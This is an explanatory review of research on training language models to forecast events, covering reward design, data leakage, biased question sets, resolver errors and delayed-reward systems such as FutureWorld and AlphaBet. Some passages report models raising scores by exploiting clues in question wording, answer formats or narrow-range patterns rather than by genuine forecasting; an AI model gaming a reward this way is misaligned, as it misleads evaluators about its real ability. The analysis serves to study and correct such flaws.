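The first 1 is the accuracy term, and the rest is the Brier term. The Brier term alone is equivalent to Damani and colleagues' reward, and it gives the model little incentive to guess at hard questions. If the best guess has a probability *p* of being correct, the model can expect at most *p*² from the Brier term. For a 5% chance, that is 0.0025, barely more than the 0 it gets for "Unknown". The accuracy term raises the maximum expected reward to *p* + *p*², or 0.0525. Because the accuracy term does not depend on the stated confidence, the model still maximizes its expected reward by stating *p*.

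The model trained on the Brier term alone answered "Unknown" to about 40% of questions, compared with 4% for the model trained on both terms. On 207 validation questions from the Guardian, training on both terms gave higher accuracy and an equally good Brier score. Training on accuracy alone made the model so overconfident that it would have scored better by always stating zero confidence.

The final run made five passes over the data and took about 1,000 GPU-hours. Chandak and colleagues saw no notable difference between training in date order and in random order. Lightning Rod Labs had insisted on one pass in date order for its 14-billion-parameter model because repeated questions led to overfitting. The two groups used different models and questions, and neither published figures on this point, so it is unclear when the order matters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*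 argues that training in date order gives the model practice only in short-range forecasting, because by the time it reaches a question, it has already trained on events from shortly before.

### What OpenForecaster gained

The main test used 302 questions from May to August 2025. Chandak and colleagues took them from five outlets that had supplied no training articles, including Al Jazeera and Fox News. OpenForecaster-8B answered about a third of them correctly. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size. It was also more accurate than Qwen3-235B, but less accurate than several other large models.

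On 86 yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from FutureX, an outside benchmark, it was the most accurate of the models by a large margin, and its Brier score was close to the best. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it outperformed DeepSeek R1 but did clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B, which it had beaten on other questions.

The kind of question in the training set also affects accuracy. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 free-form questions, on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, or on 10,000 of each. They then scored it on the Guardian questions, where a higher score is better and stating no confidence scores 0. The model started at −0.009. Free-form training raised its score to 0.086, the mixture to 0.065, and yes-or-no training only to 0.004. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, however, only the mixture and the yes-or-no set helped, so the final training set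 includes 2,000 Metaculus questions.

Some of the improvement came from the model becoming less confident in wrong answers. One validation question asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by July 30, 2025. The answer was India. Before training, the model named South Korea with 85% confidence, because an article mentioned a 25% tariff on Samsung. After 400 steps, its confidence was 60%. After 800 steps, it was still wrong but only 30% confident, which raised its score from −0.72 to −0.09. Accuracy also rose on world news, from 22% to 33%, though on only 20 questions. It did not change on 37 sports questions.

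The training also made the model's probabilities for long-term events somewhat more consistent with one another. The paper's text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures, but its detailed results show only 15% and 4%. The probabilities of an event and its opposite, which should add up to 1, became less consistent.

### Articles with the wrong date

The gains in both experiments mean little if the forecasting models had access to the answers. Xu and colleagues distinguish between feature leakage, in which the model's input contains information from after the forecast date, and parametric leakage, in which the model learned the outcome in its original training.

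Wrongly dated articles are a common source of feature leakage. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a search for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize. The search engine was set to return only pages from January to September 2024, but it returned a page dated January 14 that mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

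In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran searches on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, allowing only pages from before each question opened, and had a language model check the results for later information. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

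The leaks take several forms. For a question on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a 2016 article with a list of related stories beside it, including one about a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also leak an answer. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which settled a question about whether there would be a war by 2024.

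To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B different sets of pages for 93 questions. With clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages at all. With pages that contained the answer or a strong hint, it scored 0.108. The researchers chose questions for which Google had returned the answer, so the effect on an ordinary set of questions would be smaller. But even if only some of the questions have leaks, the leaks can improve the score more than training usually does.

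As one defence against leaks, the system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) first restricts the search by date, then has a language model reject pages whose content is too recent. This filtering can miss subtle leaks. It also removes pages that may have contained misleading news before someone updated them, so the remaining evidence is better than what a forecaster would have had at the time.

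Chandak and colleagues avoided live search. They used CommonCrawl News, a public archive that saves copies of news pages every month, so later edits cannot reach the forecaster. The one-month gap before the resolution date adds protection, but it fails if a newspaper reports an event late. When the researchers checked draft test questions, about 30% had a resolution date more than a month from the date that a search found. They corrected this for the test set but, because of the cost, not for the training set, so the forecaster may have read the answers to some training questions.

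### Search engines shaped by later events

A search can leak information even if every page it returns is old and unchanged, because today's search engine ranks the old pages by relevance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently in the results, although most people outside China first heard of it during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned an article on how the US Electoral College works. The link between that date and the Electoral College became widely known only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

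Filtering the pages cannot fix this, because the pages themselves contain no information from after the forecast date. A program that ranks articles by how often they contain the search words has no knowledge of later events, and neither does a ranking model from before the forecast date, but both are likely to find worse articles. Chandak and colleagues ranked passages with a model from the Qwen3 family, so for questions about 2024, the choice of passages could still reflect later events.

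### Knowledge from after the cutoff

Parametric leakage is harder to detect because developers do not guarantee the knowledge cutoffs they publish. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When asked about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, the model responded that it had no information about one. When the prompt gave the model's cutoff as November 2023, the model described their meeting in San Francisco on November 15. This suggests that its training data extended past the stated cutoff but does not prove it, since newspapers in October had already discussed a possible visit and the model could have guessed the date.

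*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends leaving a gap of a few months after a model's stated cutoff or, more safely, using only events from after its release. Chandak and colleagues took the safer option. Qwen3 has no official cutoff, but it came out in April 2025, and their test questions begin in May. The *Future-as-Label* tests begin in February 2025, before the release, so leakage is possible. It was probably not extensive, because a model that remembered many of the answers would have scored much better than 0.247 before training.

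Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a given date does not work. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports that GPT-5 labeled 39% of a set of financial facts as known. When told to answer as if it were an earlier date, it labeled 1% as known, but its accuracy hardly changed. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) finds the same for forecasting questions, even where the model's written reasoning appears to use nothing from after the date. *WorldReasoner* (2026) instead drops, for each model, the questions that began before that model's training cutoff.

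Strict filtering leaves less data. Developers now release models soon after their cutoffs and replace them quickly, so few events fall between a model's cutoff and the present. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes training on older events that models recall poorly, mixed with events that never happened. Chandak and colleagues included questions from early 2024 in their training set because Qwen3 usually responds as if 2024 were in the future. They accepted some risk that the model would recall an outcome, in which case training would reward recall instead of forecasting.

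### Questions that have already resolved

Choosing only resolved questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher in 2025 could test a model on this question because it had resolved. But the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the question could only have resolved by 2025 if the answer was "no".

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Halawi and colleagues' dataset includes a question on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. By early 2024 it could have resolved only to "yes", because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, at least 3.8% of the dataset's questions had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of another dataset was trivial to forecast for the same reason.

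The defence is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by now. The question about a ceasefire before March 1, 2026 can be kept because that date has passed, but the question about Sudan can't be kept until 2036.

### Events that newspapers report

Newspapers mostly report things that happened, so when a model writes a yes-or-no question from an article, the answer tends to be "yes". The details often give this away. One dataset includes a question that nobody would have asked unless the event had happened: whether someone would discover a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street during a few days of November 2024.

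*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* tested how much such clues reveal by training a small language model from 2021 on questions from this dataset, without giving it any news. The model chose the correct one of four options up to 80% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the same approach reached only 55%, against 50% for guessing. Adding a slightly altered copy of each question that has the opposite answer partly fixes the problem, but it doesn't remove questions that nobody would have asked beforehand.

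Free-form questions can't be biased towards "yes" answers, but their wording can still reveal that something happened. Chandak and colleagues give the example of who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine by July 17, 2025, which implies that there will be a new prime minister by then. The model practises choosing between candidates, but not judging whether the change will happen.

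The background can also hint at the answer. Another validation question asked who would give Harvard a week to produce records on its exchange visitors, and its background mentioned that the Secretary of State issues such directives. Before training, the model followed the news articles and named Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security. After 800 training steps, it relied on the background and correctly named Marco Rubio. The model had become better at using clues in the question, which improves its results on this test but doesn't help with real forecasting.

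*Future-as-Label* largely avoids this problem because the question writer works only from earlier articles. In the later collection built the same way, 27% of training questions resolved to "yes". A milder bias may remain because the researchers discard questions that the resolver cannot settle. Newspapers seldom report that nothing happened, so questions whose answer is "no" may be discarded more often.

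### Errors in the recorded outcome

Bosse and colleagues avoided leakage by waiting for their questions to resolve. Their system wrote 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025, gathered the news in October and looked up the outcomes in January 2026. FutureWorld similarly trains on questions that are still open. But a person or a program still has to record the outcomes, and automatic resolvers make mistakes.

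Bosse and colleagues resolved the questions with three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and used a fourth agent, based on Anthropic's Opus 4.5, to settle disagreements. An expert then checked 100 of the outcomes by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found four errors. The agents had recorded one "yes" and one "no" wrongly, and had answered two questions that should have been void because the necessary data did not exist. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

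Even a few errors affect what a model learns about unlikely events. If the resolver reverses a share η of outcomes at random, an event with a true chance *q* appears to happen with frequency

η + (1 − 2η)*q*.

If 2% of outcomes are reversed, an event with a 1% chance appears to happen about 3% of the time, and a proper score rewards the model for forecasting 3%. Ignoring these errors is especially harmful under the log score, because one wrongly recorded outcome can produce an enormous penalty. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* analyses a simple precaution, in which a forecaster reports the true probabilities but raises any below a fixed floor to that floor and lowers any above a matching ceiling to that ceiling. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the floor with the best average log score is 2η/(1 + 2η), where η is the fraction of outcomes reversed.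 When η is 2%, the floor is 3.8% and the ceiling is 96.2%.

If a resolver repeats the same mistake on thousands of training questions, the model can raise its reward by learning to predict the mistake. Turtel and colleagues argue that their resolver's errors only add noise because it isn't shown the forecasts. This is true only if the errors are random, and some are not. For example, on their own, the three Gemini agents would not have declared any of the 1,499 questions void, because they tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed that source.

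## FutureWorld: training on questions that are still open

Training on past events requires hiding all later news from the model, and attempts to do this often fail. *FutureWorld*, published in April 2026 by researchers at the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing and several Chinese universities, describes a system that instead trains an agent on events due the next day. The answers do not exist yet, so the agent can search the live web without finding them. However, the system cannot give a reward until the outcome is known.

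### Five hundred questions each evening

Every day, a program collects upcoming events from 72 websites and uses fixed templates to turn them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 will be between 84 and 85°F. A language model from ByteDance then removes questions that are trivial, unsafe to publish, or impossible to settle with public evidence. On average, about 2,050 questions a day remain.

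A second program picks 500 of these, balancing the topics and avoiding very similar questions. Otherwise a batch might contain a dozen questions about different temperature ranges for one city, which together provide little more information than a single question. Some questions come with background text that helps the filter, but the program removes it before the agent forecasts, in case it contains hints.

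The agent makes four attempts at each question. In each attempt, it must search Google at least once and can search again after reading the results. It then gives a probability. Unlike training on a fixed set of articles, training on these attempts can also improve how the model searches.

### Storing a forecast until its answer arrives

Standard reinforcement-learning software requires a reward as soon as a rollout ends. FutureWorld modifies one such program, verl-tool, to save rollouts without rewards and complete them later. At 20:00 each day, the agent receives questions that should resolve the next day. The program stores the agent's searches, search results, reasoning and final probability. At 20:30 the next day, it looks up the outcomes, adds a reward to each stored rollout and updates the model. Each website has its own lookup program because sites publish results in different formats.

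The reward is the negative Brier score, or −1 if the response has no valid probability. GRPO compares the four rollouts on each question.

A stored rollout mixes the model's own text with Google search results. Training on all of it would also teach the model to write search results. The program therefore masks the results, which keeps them in the rollout as context but leaves them out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The update can still make useful queries and sound inferences from the results more likely.

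Over five days, the program could not find the outcome of 35.65% of questions at the scheduled time. Waiting one more day reduced this to 20%, but the researchers chose to discard unanswered questions and keep to the daily schedule, which leaves about 320 usable questions a day. Government statistics often appear a day or more late and some events are postponed or cancelled, so discarding these questions skews training towards subjects whose results appear promptly.

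### Eight days of training

The researchers trained three small open models for eight consecutive days on two Nvidia A100 processors: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They saved a copy of each model every day, then gave all the copies the same daily batch of 500 questions and scored them once the outcomes were available.

Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, while Brier scores and calibration error fell. After eight days, the models beat their untrained versions in most subject areas. The paper presents these gains in charts without stating their average size, which makes them hard to compare with gains from training on past questions. In a separate four-day test, Qwen2.5-3B generally improved more when it received more questions each day.

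The fall in calibration error is slightly surprising. *FutureWorld* describes GRPO as normalizing the rewards within each group. This suggests the ordinary version, which divides by the rewards' spread and tends to cause overconfidence. Eight days may have been too short for overconfidence to develop, since the model received only about 80 updates if each one used 32 questions.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with foresight. The answer is usually no when a question asks whether a temperature will fall within a narrow range, so a model can improve its score by learning to give such questions low probabilities. It can also improve by learning to answer in the required format, because the test counted an invalid response as a forecast of 50%.

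The researchers also scored the models on one day of a separate benchmark, which gives some evidence about format because it includes multiple-choice and numerical questions as well as yes-or-no ones. GPT-5.5 had selected relatively easy questions for it. The maximum score is 100.

| Model | Before training | After eight days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 (8B) | 13.6 | 34.5 |
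| Qwen3-4B | 55.0 | 52.1 |

Before training, Qwen2.5-3B scored zero because it almost never followed the required answer format, so much of its gain probably came from learning the format. Qwen3-4B, the best of the three before training, did not improve. The test is too small for firm conclusions, since the benchmark includes at most five yes-or-no questions a day and one changed answer can move that part of the score by 20 points. The DeepSeek model's gain is more encouraging because training included only yes-or-no questions.

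Testing on a single day is also a weakness of the main experiment. When the researchers ran six leading models on the benchmark for four days, all of them did much worse on the third day. The mix of questions changes with weekends and holidays, and an eight-day training run covers barely more than one weekly cycle.

### Many forecasts at once, few rounds in a row

FutureWorld's one-day horizon keeps the feedback lag short. A training system with a longer horizon can still process as many questions per day, because thousands can be pending at once. With 500 new questions a day and a 90-day horizon, 45,000 questions would be pending once the system had run for 90 days, and 500 answers would arrive every day from then on.

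The lag limits how many rounds can build on one another, because the model learns from each round's outcomes before making the next round's forecasts.

| Forecast horizon | Questions waiting at 500 a day | Successive rounds per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 500 | 365 |
| 7 days | 3,500 | 52 |
| 90 days | 45,000 | 4 |
| 1 year | 182,500 | 1 |

Using more questions per round makes each update more reliable, but it doesn't replace another round. If the first update makes the model overconfident, correcting it requires outcomes for forecasts made by the updated model. At a 90-day horizon, those outcomes take 90 days to arrive, however many questions the first round included.

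Even FutureWorld does not reach the limit of 365 rounds. The agent receives Tuesday's questions at 20:00, half an hour before the program looks up the answers to Monday's. If the agent starts forecasting immediately, it cannot use Monday's outcomes until it makes Wednesday's forecasts, so a full round takes two days.

### Learning from an older model's forecasts

With daily updates and a 90-day horizon, each stored rollout comes from a model about 90 updates old by the time its reward arrives, so the current model may no longer make the same errors.

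Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.70 and an old version of the model forecast 0.75, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95. Over many such questions, 0.75 scores best, so training on these rollouts reinforces that forecast. If the current model already forecasts 0.70, the update moves its forecast away from the true chance.

The usual correction weights each rollout by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the old one. This works poorly when the two models have diverged. If the current model gives each of 1,000 tokens 1.01 times the probability the old one did, the whole text is about 21,000 times as likely, and a few rollouts can dominate the update. GRPO applies the weights token by token and clips them, which keeps training stable but makes the correction incomplete.

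Developers could instead save the search results and, once the outcome is known, have the current model make a new forecast from them. The saved pages contain no later news, so this avoids most leakage. But the model can only use the pages the old version found, so it gets no practice at searching. It may also have learned about the outcome by training on related questions that resolved earlier.

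The world also changes before a question resolves, so a reward that arrives in July for a forecast made in April reinforces what worked in April. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that is trained on economic indicators during a boom and may then do badly in a downturn. A shorter lag does not remove this weakness, because training on a short recent period has it too.

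### Which step deserved the reward

An agent might run four searches, find a useful poll in the second, misread an article in the third and still give a good probability. The single reward at the end applies to all of these steps.

Comparing rollouts on the same question helps a little. If the agents that found the poll tend to score better, training will gradually favour searches like theirs. But with only four rollouts per question, many other differences between the rollouts also get credit. A longer horizon makes credit harder to assign because more happens after the forecast that no search could have revealed. Reading the stored reasoning does not fully solve the problem either because, as Xu and colleagues warn, agents can reach conclusions that their earlier steps do not support.

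### How many outcomes it takes

Noise makes the delay more costly, because averaging it out takes many outcomes and each one requires a wait.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.70, and one forecaster says 0.65 while another says 0.70. If the event happens, the second forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.0325. If it does not, the first forecaster's is better by 0.0675. The second forecaster's average advantage is

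0.7 × 0.0325 − 0.3 × 0.0675 = 0.0025.

The standard deviation of the difference on one question is about 0.0458, or 18 times the average. Over *n* independent questions of this kind, the standard error is 0.0458/√*n*. The average advantage reaches two standard errors when

*n* = (2 × 0.0458 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,340.

More generally, if the true chance is *q* and the worse forecast is off by *d*, the number of questions needed is

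*n* = 16*q*(1 − *q*)/*d*².

Detecting an error of 0.10 at the same true chance takes about 340 questions, and detecting an error of 0.02 takes 8,400. These numbers are optimistic, because even with 1,340 questions the observed difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Raising the chance of reaching that threshold to 80% takes about 2,700 questions.

FutureWorld's eight days of training supplied roughly 2,600 usable outcomes, if answers went missing at the same rate throughout. The four rollouts on each question share one outcome, so they do not increase this number, and asking about the same event on several dates does not add independent outcomes.

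A model can improve with fewer outcomes than this because training does not require a significance test before each update. Training can quickly correct a large error that affects many questions, such as giving every narrow temperature range too high a probability, but small errors that affect only a few kinds of question are much harder to remove.

Developers of strong systems often look for improvements this small. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, gave nine agents based on leading language models an extra step for modeling how the world works. On past questions, the step improved their Brier scores by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and only four of the nine gains were individually significant. The largest gain is about the size of the 0.0025 advantage in the example.

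The calculation also assumes the questions are independent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that the 2024 US presidential election influenced the answers to many questions in one period. A model that confidently bet on the winner could have scored well on all of them from one lucky guess, and training would have reinforced its confidence each time. If the score differences on every pair of questions had a correlation of only 0.01, even an unlimited number of questions would provide no more information than 100 independent ones. Spreading the questions over separate periods helps more than adding questions about the same week.

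### Replaying the past

Training on questions that have already resolved removes the wait for outcomes but risks leaking the answers to the model. The current model can forecast, receive its reward and forecast again within minutes, so training doesn't have to rely on old rollouts from earlier versions of the model.

Replay also limits the forecast horizon. Both the forecast date and the outcome should fall after the model's knowledge cutoff, so a model whose cutoff was nine months ago has no suitable questions with a one-year horizon. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used horizons from days to several weeks. They left training on live feedback to future work.

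### Choosing short questions

FutureWorld's solution is to use questions with short horizons, which allows more rounds and keeps the stored rollouts recent. Short horizons also change what the model practises. To predict tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, a good agent finds tonight's weather forecast and judges how far it might be off. Predicting whether a government will survive the year requires different evidence, and the agent may find no existing forecast to start from.

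A training run on open questions gets more answers to questions that resolve sooner, even if its developers don't favour them. Suppose a system generates equal numbers of questions each day with horizons of one day, 30 days and one year. After 60 days, it will have received about 59 batches of answers to the one-day questions, 30 to the 30-day questions and none to the one-year questions.

Deadlines add another bias. A question about whether something will happen within 90 days can resolve early only to "yes", so training on each answer as it arrives would teach the model to forecast too high. Waiting for the deadline avoids this but gives up the early feedback.

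### Using market prices as interim rewards

Market prices are available while a question is still open. *Advancing Event Forecasting* suggests training on either the price at the forecast date or a later one. A later price reflects some of what has happened since the forecast date, but is less affected by chance than the outcome is.

Suppose a rocket launch has a 70% chance of success, and a test next month is equally likely to raise that chance to 90% or lower it to 50%. If the market prices both cases correctly, the price after the test averages 0.70, just as the outcome does, but the price's variance is only 0.04, compared with 0.21 for the outcome. Rewarding the model for closeness to this price would reduce the number of questions needed from 1,340 to about 260.

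These savings depend on the market being right. In the comparison between forecasts of 0.65 and 0.70, a price below 0.675 rewards the worse forecaster because it is closer to 0.65. If a market consistently prices such events at 0.66, training on more questions reinforces the mistake. *Advancing Event Forecasting* therefore favours market prices for events with few similar cases, and outcomes when there are many similar cases to average out the luck.

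Even good market prices leave out some information. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its forecasting system was less accurate than the price on a set of heavily traded markets, but that a weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, was more accurate than either. A reward based only on the price would have penalized every departure from it, including those that improved the average.

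Levy provides the most direct evidence for using prices. Models that Levy trained on the outcomes of past questions, with access to old versions of Wikipedia, eventually answered 50% to every question, while models trained on Polymarket prices did not. Levy concludes that prices are the better reward, but the two experiments used different questions and sources of information, and the outcome runs also divided rewards by their spread. FutureWorld's models were of similar size and improved when trained on outcomes, so noise in the outcomes does not necessarily cause this collapse by itself.

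The price-trained models soon stopped improving. Models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all ended up about equally close to the market, which Levy attributes to the short news summaries they received. In one case, the summary wrongly implied that a question about a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had resolved to "yes", and the model answered 100% when the market price was 0.6%. A price can reflect facts that the model hasn't been given, and rewarding the model for matching the price does not supply those facts.

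A reward can also combine the two signals, for example

reward = −(*p* − *y*)² − λ(*p* − *m*)²,

where *p* is the forecast, *y* the outcome, *m* the market price and λ the weight on the price. The best forecast is then (*q* + λ*m*)/(1 + λ), where *q* is the true chance. With λ = 1, a true chance of 0.70 and a price of 0.60, the model learns to forecast 0.65. This halves the market's error and also halves the standard deviation of the noise from the outcome. *Advancing Event Forecasting* proposes a similar combination, with less weight on prices from markets with few participants. The outcome part still has to wait, so the combination reduces noise more than it reduces lag.

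### From tomorrow to next year

None of the training experiments described so far tests whether skill learned on short-term questions carries over to horizons of a year or more. FutureWorld trains and tests on questions about the next day, and *Future-as-Label* covers horizons of at most several weeks. Chandak and colleagues found that training made a model's long-term forecasts somewhat more consistent with one another, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

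Some skills plausibly carry over, such as reading resolution criteria, checking how often similar events happen and avoiding unjustified certainty. But short questions are poor practice for judging slow change. If a leader has a 0.1% chance of losing office on any given day, a model that estimates 0.2% raises its expected Brier score by only 0.000001 on a one-day question. Over a year, the true chance is about 31% and the model's daily estimate compounds to 52%, which raises its expected score by 0.045.

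By the earlier formula, detecting this error takes about 16,000 independent one-day questions but only about 76 one-year questions. A system with 500 usable questions a day could collect 16,000 one-day questions in about a month, so a model could in principle learn to correct the error sooner from short questions. That would require thousands of comparable leaders whose risks are independent and stay constant from day to day. The model would also have to apply what it learned about single days to a whole year.

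A direct test would train a model on questions that resolve soon, then score it, without further training, on questions that take a year to resolve. Using open questions would mean waiting at least a year for the answers. Past questions would avoid that wait, but the model's knowledge would have to end more than a year before the test, and by then its developer would probably have replaced it.

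## AlphaBet: training the search as well as the forecast

FutureWorld's agent can search the live web, but its training has to wait for each day's answers. Training on past events avoids the wait, but an agent that searches for itself then needs an archive of old news that hides articles published after the forecast date. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released such an archive in September, together with a set of resolved questions. A month later, its first author, Liqin Ye, and another group of colleagues described AlphaBet, an agent they had trained using this archive.

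### Replaying old news

The archive holds 18.8 million English-language articles from March 2025 to May 2026, taken from CommonCrawl News, the collection of saved pages that Chandak and colleagues also used. On a given forecast date, the tool searches only articles dated that day or earlier. Most articles are dated by the publication date in the page's metadata. Where that is missing, the program uses the date the page was last modified or the date the archive saved it. Both normally fall after publication, so they tend to hide an article for too long, which is safer than showing it too early.

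A page with an old publication date can still contain later edits, so the researchers used a language model to find articles that revealed an event's outcome, and dropped those events. Hindsight in the ranking of old pages is less of a problem here than in earlier experiments because the model that ranks the articles came out in June 2025, before AlphaBet's forecast dates begin in August.

The questions are 1,568 Polymarket events, most with more than two possible outcomes. The 230 test events all opened and closed between March and May 2026, after the last training event had closed. They are what remained of 13,920 candidates after the researchers removed events that were open for less than eight days, had little trading, or had too little relevant news in the archive.

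AlphaBet also removed events whose eventual outcome had been priced as nearly certain throughout. This filter depends on how each event resolved. Suppose the market steadily gives each of 100 favourites a 97% chance, and 97 of them win. The filter discards those 97 events and keeps the three upsets. The remaining events make confident market prices look less accurate than they are, and a model trained on them may learn to give strong favourites too low a probability.

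Each event has between three and ten forecast dates. Within those limits, the number of dates is the square root of the number of eligible days, which exclude the last two days before the close. For example, an event with 30 eligible days gets five dates. The program divides the period into five equal parts and picks one day from each, favouring days when the market price moved a lot or newspapers published more than usual.

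### What the agent does on one date

The agent receives the question, its resolution criteria, the possible outcomes and the forecast date. It can then use three tools as often as it likes, up to 200 calls:

- Search returns the five most relevant articles by default, each with its title, date and a short extract.
- Read returns the text of an article that a search has found.
- Compute runs a short Python program that the agent has written.

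The prompt includes suggested uses for the last tool, such as turning past frequencies into a probability. If a volcano has erupted three times in ten years and the question has three months left, the suggested formula gives 1 − e^(−3 × 0.25/10), or about 7%. The agent can search again after any result. When it has finished, it reports a probability for every outcome.

The reward is the negative Brier score, summed over the outcomes, so it ranges from −2 to 0. Ye and colleagues subtract a penalty if the answer is malformed or the agent calls a tool that does not exist. Valid responses incur no penalty, so this doesn't change which forecast is best.

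The agent makes 16 attempts for each combination of event and date. Training compares their rewards with GRPO but doesn't divide by their standard deviation, because doing so would distort the probabilities. As in FutureWorld, the update covers the agent's search queries, so if attempts that search for a named official source tend to score better, the agent will make such searches more often.

In the basic version, the agent starts from scratch on each date. In a second version, it also writes a notebook, which it receives on the next date along with the question. The notebook contains its current probabilities, the questions it considers unresolved and a list of facts. For each fact, the agent records the date, the source and the outcomes it makes more or less likely, and it marks facts that later news has made out of date. Nothing else carries over, so the agent has to find anything it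 left out again.

### An information gap and a reporting gap

An agent can forecast badly because it missed useful evidence or because it misjudged the evidence it had. Ye and colleagues prove that, with a proper score and no leakage, the average shortfall from the best possible forecast is exactly the sum of these two parts. Let *q* be the correct probabilities given everything in the archive up to the forecast date, *h* the correct probabilities given only what the agent found, and *p* the probabilities it reports. For the Brier score,

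average shortfall = average of ‖*q* − *h*‖² + average of ‖*h* − *p*‖²,

where ‖ ‖² means squaring the difference for each outcome and adding up the squares. The first term is the information gap and the second is the reporting gap.

Suppose the question is whether a parliament will pass a bill this month, and one article in the archive reports how a small party intends to vote. The bill has a 90% chance of passing if the party supports it and a 50% chance if the party opposes it. Without the article, the two cases are equally likely.

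An agent that never finds the article should forecast 70%. That is 20 points off whether the party supports or opposes the bill, so the information gap is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, counting the errors on both "yes" and "no". If the agent overrates the evidence it has and reports 80%, it adds a reporting gap of 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, for a total of 0.10. A direct calculation gives the same total, since the gap for a forecast of 80% is 0.02 when the party supports the bill and 0.18 when it opposes it, an average of 0.10.

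The two parts add up only on average. When the party supports the bill, for example, the agent's overconfidence happens to bring it closer to the right answer. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training reduces both gaps, because a higher reward can come from reducing either one. The information gap covers only what the archive contains, so if the deciding fact appeared only in a Hungarian newspaper or on a polling website, *q* does not reflect it.

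### Training and results

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, the open model they also used to test division by the spread. Its developers released it on July 28, 2025, and the forecast dates in training run from August 2025 to February 2026, so the model can't have learned the outcomes beforehand. The training set has 1,028 events and 3,965 combinations of event and date. A run of 120 steps took about 62 hours on 136 Nvidia H200 processors, or about 8,400 processor-hours, compared with about 1,000 for OpenForecaster-8B. Much of that computing time goes into searching, since each of the 16 attempts is a separate research session.

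The tests used 343 questions from FutureX and the 230 later events, which gave 797 combinations of event and date. All the models searched the same archive.

| Forecaster | Brier score, Forecast-Dojo | Accuracy, Forecast-Dojo | Brier score, FutureX | Accuracy, FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.771 | 22.9% | 0.680 | 30.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
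| OpenForecaster training | 0.765 | 42.8% | 0.583 | 52.6% |
| BLF scaffold, no training | 0.671 | 45.8% | 0.592 | 51.1% |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 | 53.2% |
| AlphaBet, several dates, notebook | 0.630 | 49.3% | 0.545 | 55.2% |
| AlphaBet, several dates | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 50.0% | 0.497 | 58.9% |

The untrained model did only slightly better than giving every outcome the same probability. Training improved its Brier score on Forecast-Dojo by 0.105, and the 95% confidence intervals before and after training do not overlap. These intervals account for the choice of test events but not for random variation between training runs, which would take repeated runs to measure. The trained model roughly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger general model from Anthropic, on Forecast-Dojo and came fairly close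 to it on FutureX.

OpenForecaster scored poorly on the Forecast-Dojo questions despite a training set with about 50 times as many questions, partly because its single answers are a poor fit for them. After training on fixed articles, the model also did less research, with 8.3 tool calls per forecast compared with 12.4 for the untrained model.

BLF is a scaffold that makes the untrained model write down its probabilities and revise them as it searches. It scored about as well on Forecast-Dojo as the version of AlphaBet trained on one date per event, so a better procedure can help as much as a fair amount of training. The comparison favors BLF somewhat, because Ye and colleagues averaged four of its forecasts before scoring them but scored AlphaBet's individually.

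### Swapping the articles and the readers

The two gaps can't be measured directly because nobody knows *q* or *h*. Ye and colleagues instead saved the articles and extracts that the untrained model and AlphaBet had found for each test forecast, and gave them to several models that could not search. They left out the agents' queries, calculations and reasoning. Comparing one model's scores on the two agents' articles measures the value of better searching, while comparing different models' scores on the same articles measures the value of better judgment.

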